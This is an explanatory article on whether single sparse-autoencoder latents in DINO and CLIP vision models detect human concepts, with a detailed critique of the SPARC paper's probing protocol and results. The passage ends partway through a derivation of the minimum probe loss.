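# Can single sparse-autoencoder latents in DINO and CLIP detect human concepts?

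## Sparse autoencoders, DINO, CLIP and the single-unit probe

DINO and CLIP are families of neural networks that turn a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so engineers use these models as the first stage of systems that search, sort or outline images. The numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell from the 300th one that the picture shows a cat. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that represents each embedding with a few units, called latents, selected from a long list. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one thing a person could name, such as cats, stripes or snow.

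The single-unit probe tests whether one SAE latent can detect a human concept. The experimenter finds the latent that tracks the concept best, then measures how well it alone separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The probe takes little effort to run, but its results are easy to misread, and they depend heavily on how DINO and CLIP learn, what the SAE computes and which score the experimenter reports.

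### How DINO and CLIP learn

DINO learns from pictures alone, without labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The procedure takes two large crops and several small ones from each training image. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture. A small crop may contain just a cat's ear and a large one the whole animal, so the error falls only if the part and the whole produce similar outputs. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two copies' outputs would also match perfectly if both gave every picture the same output. To prevent this, the procedure subtracts a running average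 from the teacher's output and sharpens the result.

Many SAE studies use DINO's successor, DINOv2. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps the crop-matching loss and adds a second loss that trains the student to match the teacher's output at image patches hidden from the student. Its 142 million training images came from a search for images visually similar to those in curated collections, without using captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) adds a technique called Gram anchoring and reports that it keeps patch-level features from degrading during long training runs.

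Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each training step computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in a batch (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). With a batch size of 32,768, each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches, using a loss computed both from image to text and from text to image. Images and texts end up in one shared space, where the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" can itself serve as a cat detector.

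The difference in training affects which concepts one can expect to find. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model trained on them may lose fine visual detail. But captions also carry knowledge that pixels do not. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP latent that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The nearest DINOv2 latent they could find also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

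DINO and CLIP commonly use a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. For an image of this size, the version that Caron and colleagues list as ViT-B/16 has 197 vectors of 768 numbers each.

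An SAE can take either the single image-level vector or the patch vectors. Stevens and colleagues used patches, as does *CFM* (2026), a concept model built on CLIP. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. A label like "contains a cat" can be compared directly with the value of a whole-image latent. With a patch latent, researchers must first merge 196 values into one, for instance by taking the largest, and the merged value no longer shows whether the latent responded to the cat or the cushion under it.

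### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious place to look for a cat detector is among the original model's units, or neurons. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one coherent concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

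Features packed this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 where it should give 0. A readout along either of the two far directions gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81, and a negative offset can remove the 0.31. If two or three features are present at once, their errors add up and the filtering fails. Packing therefore works well when features are rare, as most visual concepts are. Few photographs contain a zebra, for example. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than two-dimensional ones. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

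Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition as a hypothesis in large language models. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because such neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Methods like SAEs can also recover interpretable features when there is no superposition.

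Single coordinates of an embedding may also be poor concept detectors because the axes can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers where an activation function acts on each axis separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with neurons, from layers where nothing singles out the axes. CLIP's final embedding seems to be of the second kind, because it comes from a linear projection and the training objective depends only on angles between vectors. Rotating all image and text embeddings together would change their coordinates but preserve those angles. A concept may well have a direction in that space, but there is little reason to expect that direction to align with a single coordinate.

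### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE searches for such directions. It takes an embedding x, computes latent values z, and rebuilds the embedding from them as x̂. In the form that Klotz and colleagues use for CLIP and DINOv2, up to notation:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc holds one pattern per latent, and a latent's value is high when the embedding matches its pattern. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent, and the rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. The vector b is a learned offset, and σ is the step that makes most latent values zero. In the original version, training minimises

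L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute latent values, and λ sets how heavily the penalty on active latents counts. No concept labels enter this formula. If some latent turns out to track cats, that is because a cat direction helped to rebuild embeddings cheaply.

The number of latents, called the dictionary size, is usually a multiple of the embedding's dimension. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives multiples from 2 to more than 100. With a multiple of 8, a 768-dimensional embedding has 6,144 latents, of which perhaps a few dozen are active for a given image.

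SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce this sparsity. The ReLU version zeroes negative values and relies on the penalty above, which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so a busy picture can have more active latents than a plain one. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents so that the early latents must give a usable reconstruction alone, which encourages the early latents to learn broad concepts and the later ones to learn finer concepts.

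In a small TopK example, each embedding has two numbers, the SAE has four latents, k is 1 and the offset b is zero. For simplicity, each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Each latent is named after the pictures that usually activate it. A photo of a striped cat has the embedding x = (1.28, 1.54).

| Latent | Direction | Value before selection | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
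| cats | (1, 0) | 1.28 | 0 |
| stripes | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| grass | (0, 1) | 1.54 | 0 |
| wheels | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.10 | 0 |

The value for stripes is 0.6 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.54 = 2.00, the largest of the four, so only that latent is kept. The decoder multiplies its direction by 2 and returns x̂ = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01, so one latent reconstructs the embedding almost perfectly. But the photo contains a cat, and the selection step set the cat latent to zero even though its value was well above zero. The grass latent had an even higher value before selection, although the photo contains no grass, because its direction is close to that of stripes. The loss rewards good reconstruction but not good concept detection.

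### The single-unit probe and its scores

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal numbers. A dense probe can use the whole embedding, while a single-unit probe uses only one latent.

1. Label a set of images as containing the concept or not.
2. On one part of the set, choose the latent that best separates the two groups.
3. Fit a decision rule to that latent. This can be a threshold, such as "active or not", or a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b)), which turns the latent's value z into a probability by means of two fitted numbers, w and b.
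4. Score the rule on images that played no part in the earlier steps.

Among 6,144 latents, some will match almost any small set of labels by chance, so the last step scores the chosen latent on images that weren't used to choose it. The choice of negative examples in step 1 matters just as much. A latent for animals or fur will pass as a cat detector if the negative examples are random photographs, but not if they are all dogs and foxes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a probe for politicians. When the negative examples are random words, the probe can't be distinguished from a detector of people, and when they are other people's names, it may just be detecting political content.

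Studies also differ in which value of the latent they use. Gao and colleagues fit their probes to values from before the selection step. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), which brought the test to DINO and CLIP, uses the sparse values that remain after it. Klotz and colleagues record only whether a latent is on or off. For the striped cat above, the probe's input would be 1.28 under the first procedure and zero under the other two.

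Now suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 50 of them with cats, and the rule is "the latent is active". The results fit in a confusion table:

| | Latent active | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the image | 40 | 10 |
| No cat | 20 | 930 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 40 / 60 = 0.67. Recall is the share of cats found, 40 / 50 = 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and is low if either is low. Accuracy is 97%, only two points above the 95% that always answering "no cat" would achieve.

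Following Gurnee and colleagues, low precision with high recall suggests that a unit is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label, such as pets when the label is "cat". High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower, such as tabby cats. This pattern is also expected from feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several latents.

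Precision, recall and F1 are each computed at a single threshold. With a higher threshold, the probe might flag 20 images, 19 of which show cats, giving a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.38. With a lower one, it might flag 150 images, 48 of which show cats, giving a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.96. Plotting precision against recall over all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of positive images, here 0.05. An AUPRC of 0.3 would be six times chance for this cat label but below chance for a label that applies to half the images. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports AUPRC for vision SAEs because its tasks test one category against all others, so positives are scarce.

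Cross-entropy loss uses a probe's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. It is the average, over all images, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. In the cat table, the best probabilities an on-off probe could give for a cat are 40/60 when the latent is active and 10/940 when it is silent. Its loss is then 0.094, and almost half of that comes from the ten missed cats. Interpreting a loss requires knowing the proportion of positives, because a probe that ignored the latent and gave every image a 5% probability would score 0.199 here, while an uninformed probe on a set with as many positives as negatives would score ln 2, about 0.693.

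### From vision neurons to SAE latents

Researchers were scoring units one by one against human labels before SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for neurons in convolutional networks, the standard vision models of the time. Their dataset, Broden, marks 1,197 concepts in images, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them with outlines. They took the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, laid these over the human outlines, and divided the area of overlap by the combined area of both. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit could pass with 95% of the combined area outside the overlap, but they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

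In their most telling experiment, they replaced the 256 units of one layer in a scene-recognition network with random mixtures of the same units, using a rotation that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but the network could still classify as well as before, because the next layer can undo the rotation. So the match between concepts and single units was real, and it depended on the layer's original axes. Measuring the layer's total information would not have revealed this.

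In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single unit for each of the same concepts with a learned combination of units. They chose the best unit on training images and scored it on separate ones, which Bau and colleagues had not done. On average, combinations scored higher in every category, and for some colours up to four times as high. When the task was to decide whether an image contained a concept, performance in most categories kept improving until the probe had about 50 units, while scenes needed around 15. Individual units also contributed to several concepts. This is unsurprising, because a layer with a few hundred channels has too few for every concept that a complicated scene may require to have its own.

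SAEs can be read as a response to that argument, because they supply thousands of units. Before the single-unit probe was applied to SAEs, Gurnee and colleagues refined it on language models. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons, for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, they found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether a text is Python code, whereas early layers represented many features with combinations of polysemantic neurons. They did not call even the clearest cases monosemantic, because they thought their methods could not establish this.

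Gao and colleagues then applied the k = 1 probe to SAE latents instead of neurons. For each of 61 yes-or-no text tasks, they fitted a logistic curve to every latent and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy. The best latents did substantially better than the best single channels of the underlying model. The test's weakness, as they noted, is that it assumes a good SAE should contain features matching the experimenter's 61 labels. An SAE that learned sensible but different features would score badly. The same problem applies to every label set in vision, though a good SAE is more likely to have a feature for "cat" than for "striped belly".

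### Three questions in one score

It is tempting to read a successful probe as proof that the model "has" a concept. That phrase covers at least three claims.

An embedding contains a concept if some classifier can extract the concept from it. Dense probes test this, and they usually succeed for common visual concepts. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), 18 of 19 linear probes on DINOv3 features and on the latents of SAEs trained on them exceeded 90% accuracy, and most of those for CLIP exceeded 85%. Because each probe could use all the features or latents at once, these results show that the SAE preserves the information, but not whether it is in one latent or spread across many.

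The single-unit probe measures whether one latent isolates the concept. Its result can change while the dense probe's result stays the same, as the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues showed, so a failure is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. A success is also ambiguous, because a latent for pasture will detect cows fairly well in any collection where most cows stand on grass. Klotz and colleagues raise this objection to label matching in general, including their own, since a latent can match a label through background or co-occurrence without encoding the labeled concept.

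The remaining claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept's representation would change the model's output. Labelling more images can't settle this, because a probe only reads the latent's values. Stevens and colleagues test it by intervention. They change one latent's value, convert the result back into the model's own activations, add back the part of the original activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and compare the output of the classifier or segmentation head that follows. If suppressing a latent for blue plumage changes the predicted bird species, the latent's direction affects the prediction. A latent can score well as a detector and still fail this test. The output can also depend heavily on a direction that matches none of the labels the experimenter tried.

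## The SPARC test: one latent per concept on 432 Open Images tasks

In their SPARC paper (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026), Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set out to learn one dictionary of latents for several models, so that latent 279, for instance, would stand for cats whether the input came from DINO, CLIP's image encoder or CLIP's text encoder. As a secondary check on their dictionaries, they measured how well the best single latent predicts each of 432 labels in Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs. The training procedure matters for interpreting the scores, because in two of the four set-ups the latents used to probe DINO can also depend on CLIP and on the photograph's caption.

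### Three encoders and one shared choice of latents

Two SAEs trained separately, one on DINO and one on CLIP, have unrelated dictionaries. Latent 279 might respond to cats in one and to staircases in the other, so a researcher who wants to compare the models must first match up their latents. SPARC builds the match into training. Each training example is a photograph with its caption, and three frozen networks turn it into three embeddings. DINOv2 gives 1,024 numbers for the photograph, CLIP's image encoder gives 768, and CLIP's text encoder gives 768 for the caption. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call each of these sources a stream. SPARC processes the three streams together:

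1. Each stream s has its own encoder, which computes one value, called a logit, for each of the 8,192 latents: h_s = W_s (x_s − b_s) + c_s. Here x_s is the embedding, W_s is a learned matrix, and b_s and c_s are learned offsets.
2. SPARC adds the logits of the three streams, latent by latent: H = h_DINO + h_image + h_text.
3. It finds the k = 64 latents with the largest sums in H. This step is Global TopK.
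4. Each stream keeps its own logits for those 64 latents, replaces any negative ones with zero, and sets the other 8,128 latents to zero. The result is the stream's sparse code, z_s.
5. Each stream's own decoder rebuilds the embedding from z_s.

For a given photograph, all three streams therefore use the same 64 latents, but with different values. The cat latent might be 3 in DINO's code and 1 in CLIP's.

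The streams need separate encoders because their embeddings differ in length and because the same concept can have different directions in image and text embeddings. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP-style models. For each of 65 object categories, they picked a latent in each SAE that distinguished the category and compared the two latents' directions. The mean cosine distance was 0.511, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. A dictionary with a single direction per latent would tend to need one cat latent for photographs and another for captions. SPARC instead gives the cat latent a separate direction in each stream.

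Choosing the same latents doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing, so SPARC adds a second constraint, the cross-reconstruction loss. Training minimises

L = Σ_s E(x_s, D_s(z_s)) + λ Σ_{s≠t} E(x_t, D_t(z_s))

where D_s is the decoder of stream s and E is a normalised squared error. The first sum has three terms, in which each stream rebuilds its own embedding. The second has six, in which each stream's code must rebuild the embedding of another stream. Suppose latent 279 meant cats in captions and staircases in DINO. Decoding a cat caption into DINO's space would then add a staircase direction to the rebuilt embedding, and the error would rise. The weight λ sets how much these six terms count. In a sweep, cross-reconstruction improved quickly up to λ of about 1 and then levelled off, while each stream's reconstruction of itself kept getting worse, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used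 λ = 1.

Training ran for 50 epochs on the densely annotated part of Open Images, which has 1.7 million training images. Because all the embeddings were computed beforehand, a run took less than 25 minutes on one H100 GPU. Every experiment used the same random seed, so the scores below don't show how much results would vary with a different seed.

### Local TopK and Universal Sparse Autoencoders

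To find out what each constraint contributes, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four versions, combining Global or Local TopK with λ = 1 or λ = 0. Under Local TopK, each stream independently picks its 64 largest logits. With Local TopK and λ = 0, nothing connects the streams, so this version amounts to three ordinary SAEs trained side by side, whose latents share only their numbering.

They also compared SPARC with *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (USAE), an earlier method for building a shared dictionary by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025). At each training step, USAE picks one model at random and computes a sparse code from that model's embeddings alone. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's own embeddings from this code. This takes less computation than SPARC. With three models, each step uses one encoding and three decodings, while SPARC uses three encodings and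 nine decodings. But USAE relies only on the reconstruction loss to make the models agree, and no step forces DINO's encoder and CLIP's encoder to activate the same latents for the same photograph.

In the original USAE experiments, which used this softer pressure, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on patch embeddings from DINOv2, from SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP) and from a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models. This is a weak criterion because a latent could still be active on different patches in each model, so the researchers also counted how often a latent that was active in one model was active in the other two for the same input. Only about the first hundred latents passed 50% on this count, and the overall proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344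 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the classifier.

Some of their latents were active only for DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and for tilted views. They link these to DINOv2's training on different crops of the same image. Global TopK would be less likely to select such a latent, because its DINO logit would have to be large enough to put the sum among the top 64 with no contribution from CLIP. A shared dictionary therefore probably under-represents what only DINO encodes.

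For the comparison with SPARC, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues retrained USAE on their own three streams, with 8,192 latents, k = 64, 50 epochs and the same batch size. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which had performed best in a sweep on SPARC. USAE uses one encoder per step, so each of its encoders received about a third as many updates as SPARC's, which may have put USAE at a disadvantage.

### How closely the streams agree

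The simplest check on a shared dictionary is whether its latents are active in every stream. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call a latent dead in a stream if it never activates there. They also used generalised Jaccard similarity to compare the images that activate a latent most strongly in different streams. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training | Active in all three streams | Active in one or two | Dead in all three | Jaccard similarity |
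|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, λ = 1 (full SPARC) | 84.4% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 0.80 |
| Global TopK, λ = 0 | 98.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.73 |
| Local TopK, λ = 1 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.26 |
| Local TopK, λ = 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.17 |
| USAE | 45.3% | 51.3% | 3.4% | 0.22 |

Global TopK almost eliminates latents that are active in some streams and dead in others. This happens almost automatically, because a latent selected for one stream is selected for all of them and can then be inactive only where its logit is negative. The full version still has about 1,280 latents that are dead in every stream. Under Local TopK with λ = 1, 45.0% of latents are dead for captions, compared with 16.5% for CLIP's image encoder and 2.4% for DINO. USAE has a similar imbalance, with 39.1%, 31.0% and 9.3%, respectively.

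To compute the Jaccard score, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest values of a latent in each stream and counted their Open Images labels. For two streams with label counts a and b, the score is

J = Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

with one term per label c. If one stream's images have 40 "human" labels, 9 "cat" labels and 1 "car" label, and the other's have 50 "human" labels, the score is 40 / (50 + 9 + 1) = 0.67. They averaged this over all latents and all pairs of streams.

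They then repeated the calculation with coarser labels. Open Images arranges its labels in a tree, so "tiger" and "leopard" can both become "carnivore", then "mammal", and finally "entity", the root that contains everything. At the root all labels are identical, and two streams can differ only in their total number of labels. The formula implies that no latent can score higher with finer labels than at the root. Full SPARC scores 0.81 at the root and 0.80 with the finest labels, which is nearly the highest score its label counts allow. Local TopK with λ = 1 scores 0.32 at the root and 0.26 with the finest labels. Most of the gap between 0.80 and 0.26 therefore remains when the labels no longer distinguish anything. Dead latents probably account for much of it, because a latent that never activates in one stream has no labels there to compare.

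The selection step also raises SPARC's score. If Global TopK chooses latent 279 for some set of photographs, the 50 that activate it most strongly in every stream come from that set. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in a study of language models, finding that shared selection causes the models to activate the same latents by construction.

Alignment looks different when measured by retrieval. The task is to find a photograph's counterpart in another stream by comparing sparse codes, and the score is the share of searches that rank the right counterpart first. From CLIP's image codes to DINO's on Open Images, full SPARC scores 35.2% and Local TopK with λ = 1 scores 36.6%, despite a Jaccard score of only 0.26. From images to captions, SPARC scores 3.4% and Local TopK 1.1%, but CLIP's original embeddings reach 9.8%. Local TopK with λ = 0 scores zero throughout,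 as expected from three unrelated dictionaries.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use label purity to test whether a latent stands for one concept. The earlier numbers don't measure this. They take the 50 images that activate a latent most strongly, and its purity is the share that belong to the most frequent category. They name the latent after that category if its purity exceeds 0.3. This rule is lenient, since a latent can be named "cat" when only 16 of its 50 images show cats. They named more than 500 latents "person" and nearly 300 "car". When they added up the activations of all latents with one of these names, the sum was often above zero for images with neither people nor cars. They consider this mainly a limitation of naming latents by their most frequent category.

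They also tested whether named latents respond to the right part of the picture. For each object class in MS-COCO, a dataset with outlined objects, they added up the latents that were often active for the class and used a gradient-based method to find which image regions contributed to the total. These regions overlapped only modestly with the human outlines, with a mean overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.137 for DINO and 0.131 for CLIP. The same evaluation gave 0.305 for DETR, an object-detection network, which they treat as an upper bound for the method.

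### The probe protocol

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran the single-unit probe separately for each stream and each training version:

1. The Open Images test set has 112,699 images and 601 labels. They kept the 432 labels with at least 50 positive images.
2. For each label, they drew as many negative images at random as there were positive ones.
3. They split this balanced set into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same proportion of positives in each part.
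4. They ranked the latents by how many positive training images activated them, and kept the top 20.
5. They fitted a logistic curve to each of the 20 and chose the latent with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation images.
6. They computed the loss of that latent on the test images, and averaged the losses over all 432 labels.

Every training version used the same images, so differences between versions don't come from easier or harder test sets. But the sets are very small for rare labels. A label with 50 positives has 100 images, with 70 for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. Choosing among 20 latents from 15 images leaves a lot to chance, and a single confident mistake can change the test loss considerably. The average weights rare and common labels equally.

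The ranking in step 4 can also discard the best latent. It counts only activations on positive images, so latents that are active on almost every image rank high. For example, a label might have 35 positive and 35 negative training images. A latent that is active on 34 of the positives and 33 of the negatives is useless as a detector, with a loss of about 0.69. Another that is active on 15 of the positives and none of the negatives would have a loss of about 0.52. The first ranks higher, and if 20 latents like the first exist, the second never gets a probe. For a label such as "tie", latents for people and clothing could easily fill the top 20. Gao and colleagues, whose method Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues followed, avoided this problem by fitting a probe to every latent.

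The SPARC paper is unclear about what the probe received as input. The main text describes probes on the sparse values in z_s. The appendix describes converting each value to 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, but its list of probe settings again gives the latent's activation value as the input. With on-off inputs, a logistic probe can produce only two probabilities. A latent with a value of 5 for cats and 0.1 for dogs would give the probe the same input for both.

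The fitting procedure also affects the scale, because its standard penalty on large weights keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1 when there are few training images. With on-off inputs and 70 training images, even a latent that matched the label perfectly would get probabilities of about 0.88 for the correct answers and a loss of about 0.12. The effect disappears with thousands of images. Because of this penalty, the short candidate list and the possible loss of strength information, the reported losses are more likely to understate than to overstate what the best latent could do.

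### Better alignment without better detection

The table gives the mean test losses for the four versions. Lower is better, and an uninformed probe on balanced labels would score 0.693.

| Training | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, λ = 1 (full SPARC) | 0.5355 | 0.5646 | 0.5409 |
| Global TopK, λ = 0 | 0.5336 | 0.4942 | 0.5194 |
| Local TopK, λ = 1 | 0.4990 | 0.5363 | 0.5170 |
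| Local TopK, λ = 0 | 0.5238 | 0.4904 | 0.5265 |

The USAE losses are between 0.637 and 0.649 in the three streams. All the versions beat chance, but by moderate margins. An on-off probe that correctly classified 77% of positives and 77% of negatives would have a loss of about 0.54.

Full SPARC has the highest Jaccard similarity of the four versions in the table (0.80, compared with 0.73 for Global TopK with λ = 0), but also the highest loss in every stream. Its loss is higher than that of three independent SAEs (Local TopK, λ = 0) by 0.012 for CLIP images, 0.014 for DINO and 0.074 for captions. So the training that made latent 279 correspond across models did not make single latents better at detecting labels, and for captions it made them clearly worse.

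Alignment itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Global TopK with λ = 0 reaches a Jaccard similarity of 0.73, and its average loss over the three streams is 0.516, almost the same as the 0.514 of the independent SAEs. Local TopK with λ = 1 averages 0.517. Only combining both constraints raises the average noticeably, to 0.547. That version also has the most latents that are dead in all streams, which leaves fewer to choose from. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues write that losses tend to be lower without the cross-reconstruction loss, and this holds in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions are the two image streams under Local TopK, where adding cross-reconstruction lowered the loss from 0.524 to 0.499 for CLIP images and from 0.527 to 0.517 for DINO. Perhaps having to rebuild caption embeddings pushed the image latents towards things that people name, but with one run per version this is only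 a guess.

The caption results are the most sensitive to training. Without the cross-reconstruction loss, a single caption latent predicts what is in the photograph better than a single latent from either image encoder. Open Images captions tend to list objects ("In this image I can see a bed"), and the labels are object names, which helps explain this result. With the cross-reconstruction loss, the caption latents must also help rebuild two image embeddings, and their probe loss rises under both kinds of TopK.

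USAE has poor alignment and also detects concepts poorly. Its Jaccard similarity of 0.22 is close to that of the Local TopK versions, but its probe losses are only about 0.05 below chance. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the method and how much to the training budget. Ognev and colleagues trained USAE and SPARC with joint selection on four language models until performance levelled off. On average, USAE explained 76% of the variance in the models' activations and SPARC explained 73%. That comparison measured reconstruction on text, so it doesn't contradict the probe results, but it makes USAE's poor probe results weak evidence against the method in general.

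Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues caution that their probe assumes each labelled attribute corresponds to an isolated latent direction, and that differences in loss need not reflect alignment, interpretability or general usefulness. The first caveat matters most here, because feature splitting alone would give "vehicle" a poor score, for example if buses, bicycles and boats each had a separate latent.

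### How captions can affect DINO's latents

The DINO column seems to answer whether single DINO latents detect concepts, but under Global TopK it may not describe DINO alone. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do not present the point as a problem for the probe. It is an inference from the steps that define the sparse code. A DINO latent j is active only if two conditions hold. Its DINO logit must be positive, and its summed logit

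H_j = h_DINO,j + h_image,j + h_text,j

must be among the 64 largest. Two of the three terms in this sum come from CLIP, and one of those comes from the caption.

An example with two latents and k = 1 illustrates the effect. A photograph shows a cat on a sofa next to a cushion. Its caption mentions the sofa and cushion but not the cat.

| Latent | DINO logit | CLIP image logit | Caption logit | Sum |
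|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| cushions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Global TopK selects cushions, so DINO's code is 0 for cats and 0.5 for cushions, although its logit for cats was four times its logit for cushions. If the caption had been "a cat asleep on a sofa", with logits of 2.5 for cats and −0.5 for cushions, the sums would be 5.5 and 1.5. DINO's cat latent would then have a value of 2.0, even though the photograph and its DINO embedding are unchanged. Under Local TopK, DINO's cat latent would be active with either caption.

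A probe on DINO's latents could therefore benefit from captions that name the labelled object, or suffer from captions that leave it out. On-off inputs would make the problem worse, since they discard the strength of the DINO logit and keep only its sign and the joint selection. The streams may also influence the sum unequally, because a stream with larger logits has more effect on it. In an extreme case, Ognev and colleagues added up the values without rescaling in their shared SAE for four language models, and one model accounted for 93% of the total. Activation sizes in those models differ by a factor of about a thousand, so the imbalance between DINO and CLIP is likely to be smaller.

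The inference assumes that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed the test codes with all three inputs present, as in their equations. The complete absence of partly dead latents in full SPARC fits joint selection. The low retrieval scores fit it less well, because a photograph and its caption would then share the same 64 latents and should be easy to match. If each stream selected its latents alone at test time, the encoders would be working without the joint selection they were trained with. Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC both ways on language models. When each model selected alone, the share of variance explained fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for three of the models and from 63% to 25% for the fourth, Gemma.

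Local TopK with λ = 0 is the cleaner test of DINO because its DINO latents depend only on DINO's embeddings, both in training and at test time. Local TopK with λ = 1 also selects DINO's latents from DINO's logits alone, but CLIP and the captions influenced the training of its encoder. With λ = 0, the best single latent scores 0.5265 on average for DINO and 0.5238 for CLIP's image encoder. The difference is less than 0.003, so CLIP's training with captions gave its single latents little or no advantage over DINO's on these 432 labels.

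## What a probe loss of 0.54 means

The best single latents of DINO and CLIP have about the same loss, but the losses are hard to interpret. A perfect probe would score 0 and an uninformed one 0.693, and the averages for the four SPARC versions lie between 0.49 and 0.57. If a latent is either on or off, its false-positive and false-negative rates determine the lowest loss it can reach. We can therefore use a loss to narrow down the error rates, but many pairs of rates fit the same loss.

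### The lowest loss an on-off latent can reach

Let t be the share of positive images on which the latent is active (its recall), and f the share of negative images on which it is active (its false-alarm rate). In a balanced set, the share of positives among the images that activate the latent is

p_on = t / (t + f)

and the share among the images that leave it silent is

p_off = (1 − t) / (2 − t − f)

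A probe that sees only "on" or "off" can do no better than to give these two shares as its probabilities. Its loss is then

L_min = ((t + f) / 2) × H(p_on) + ((2 − t − f) / 2) × H(p_off)

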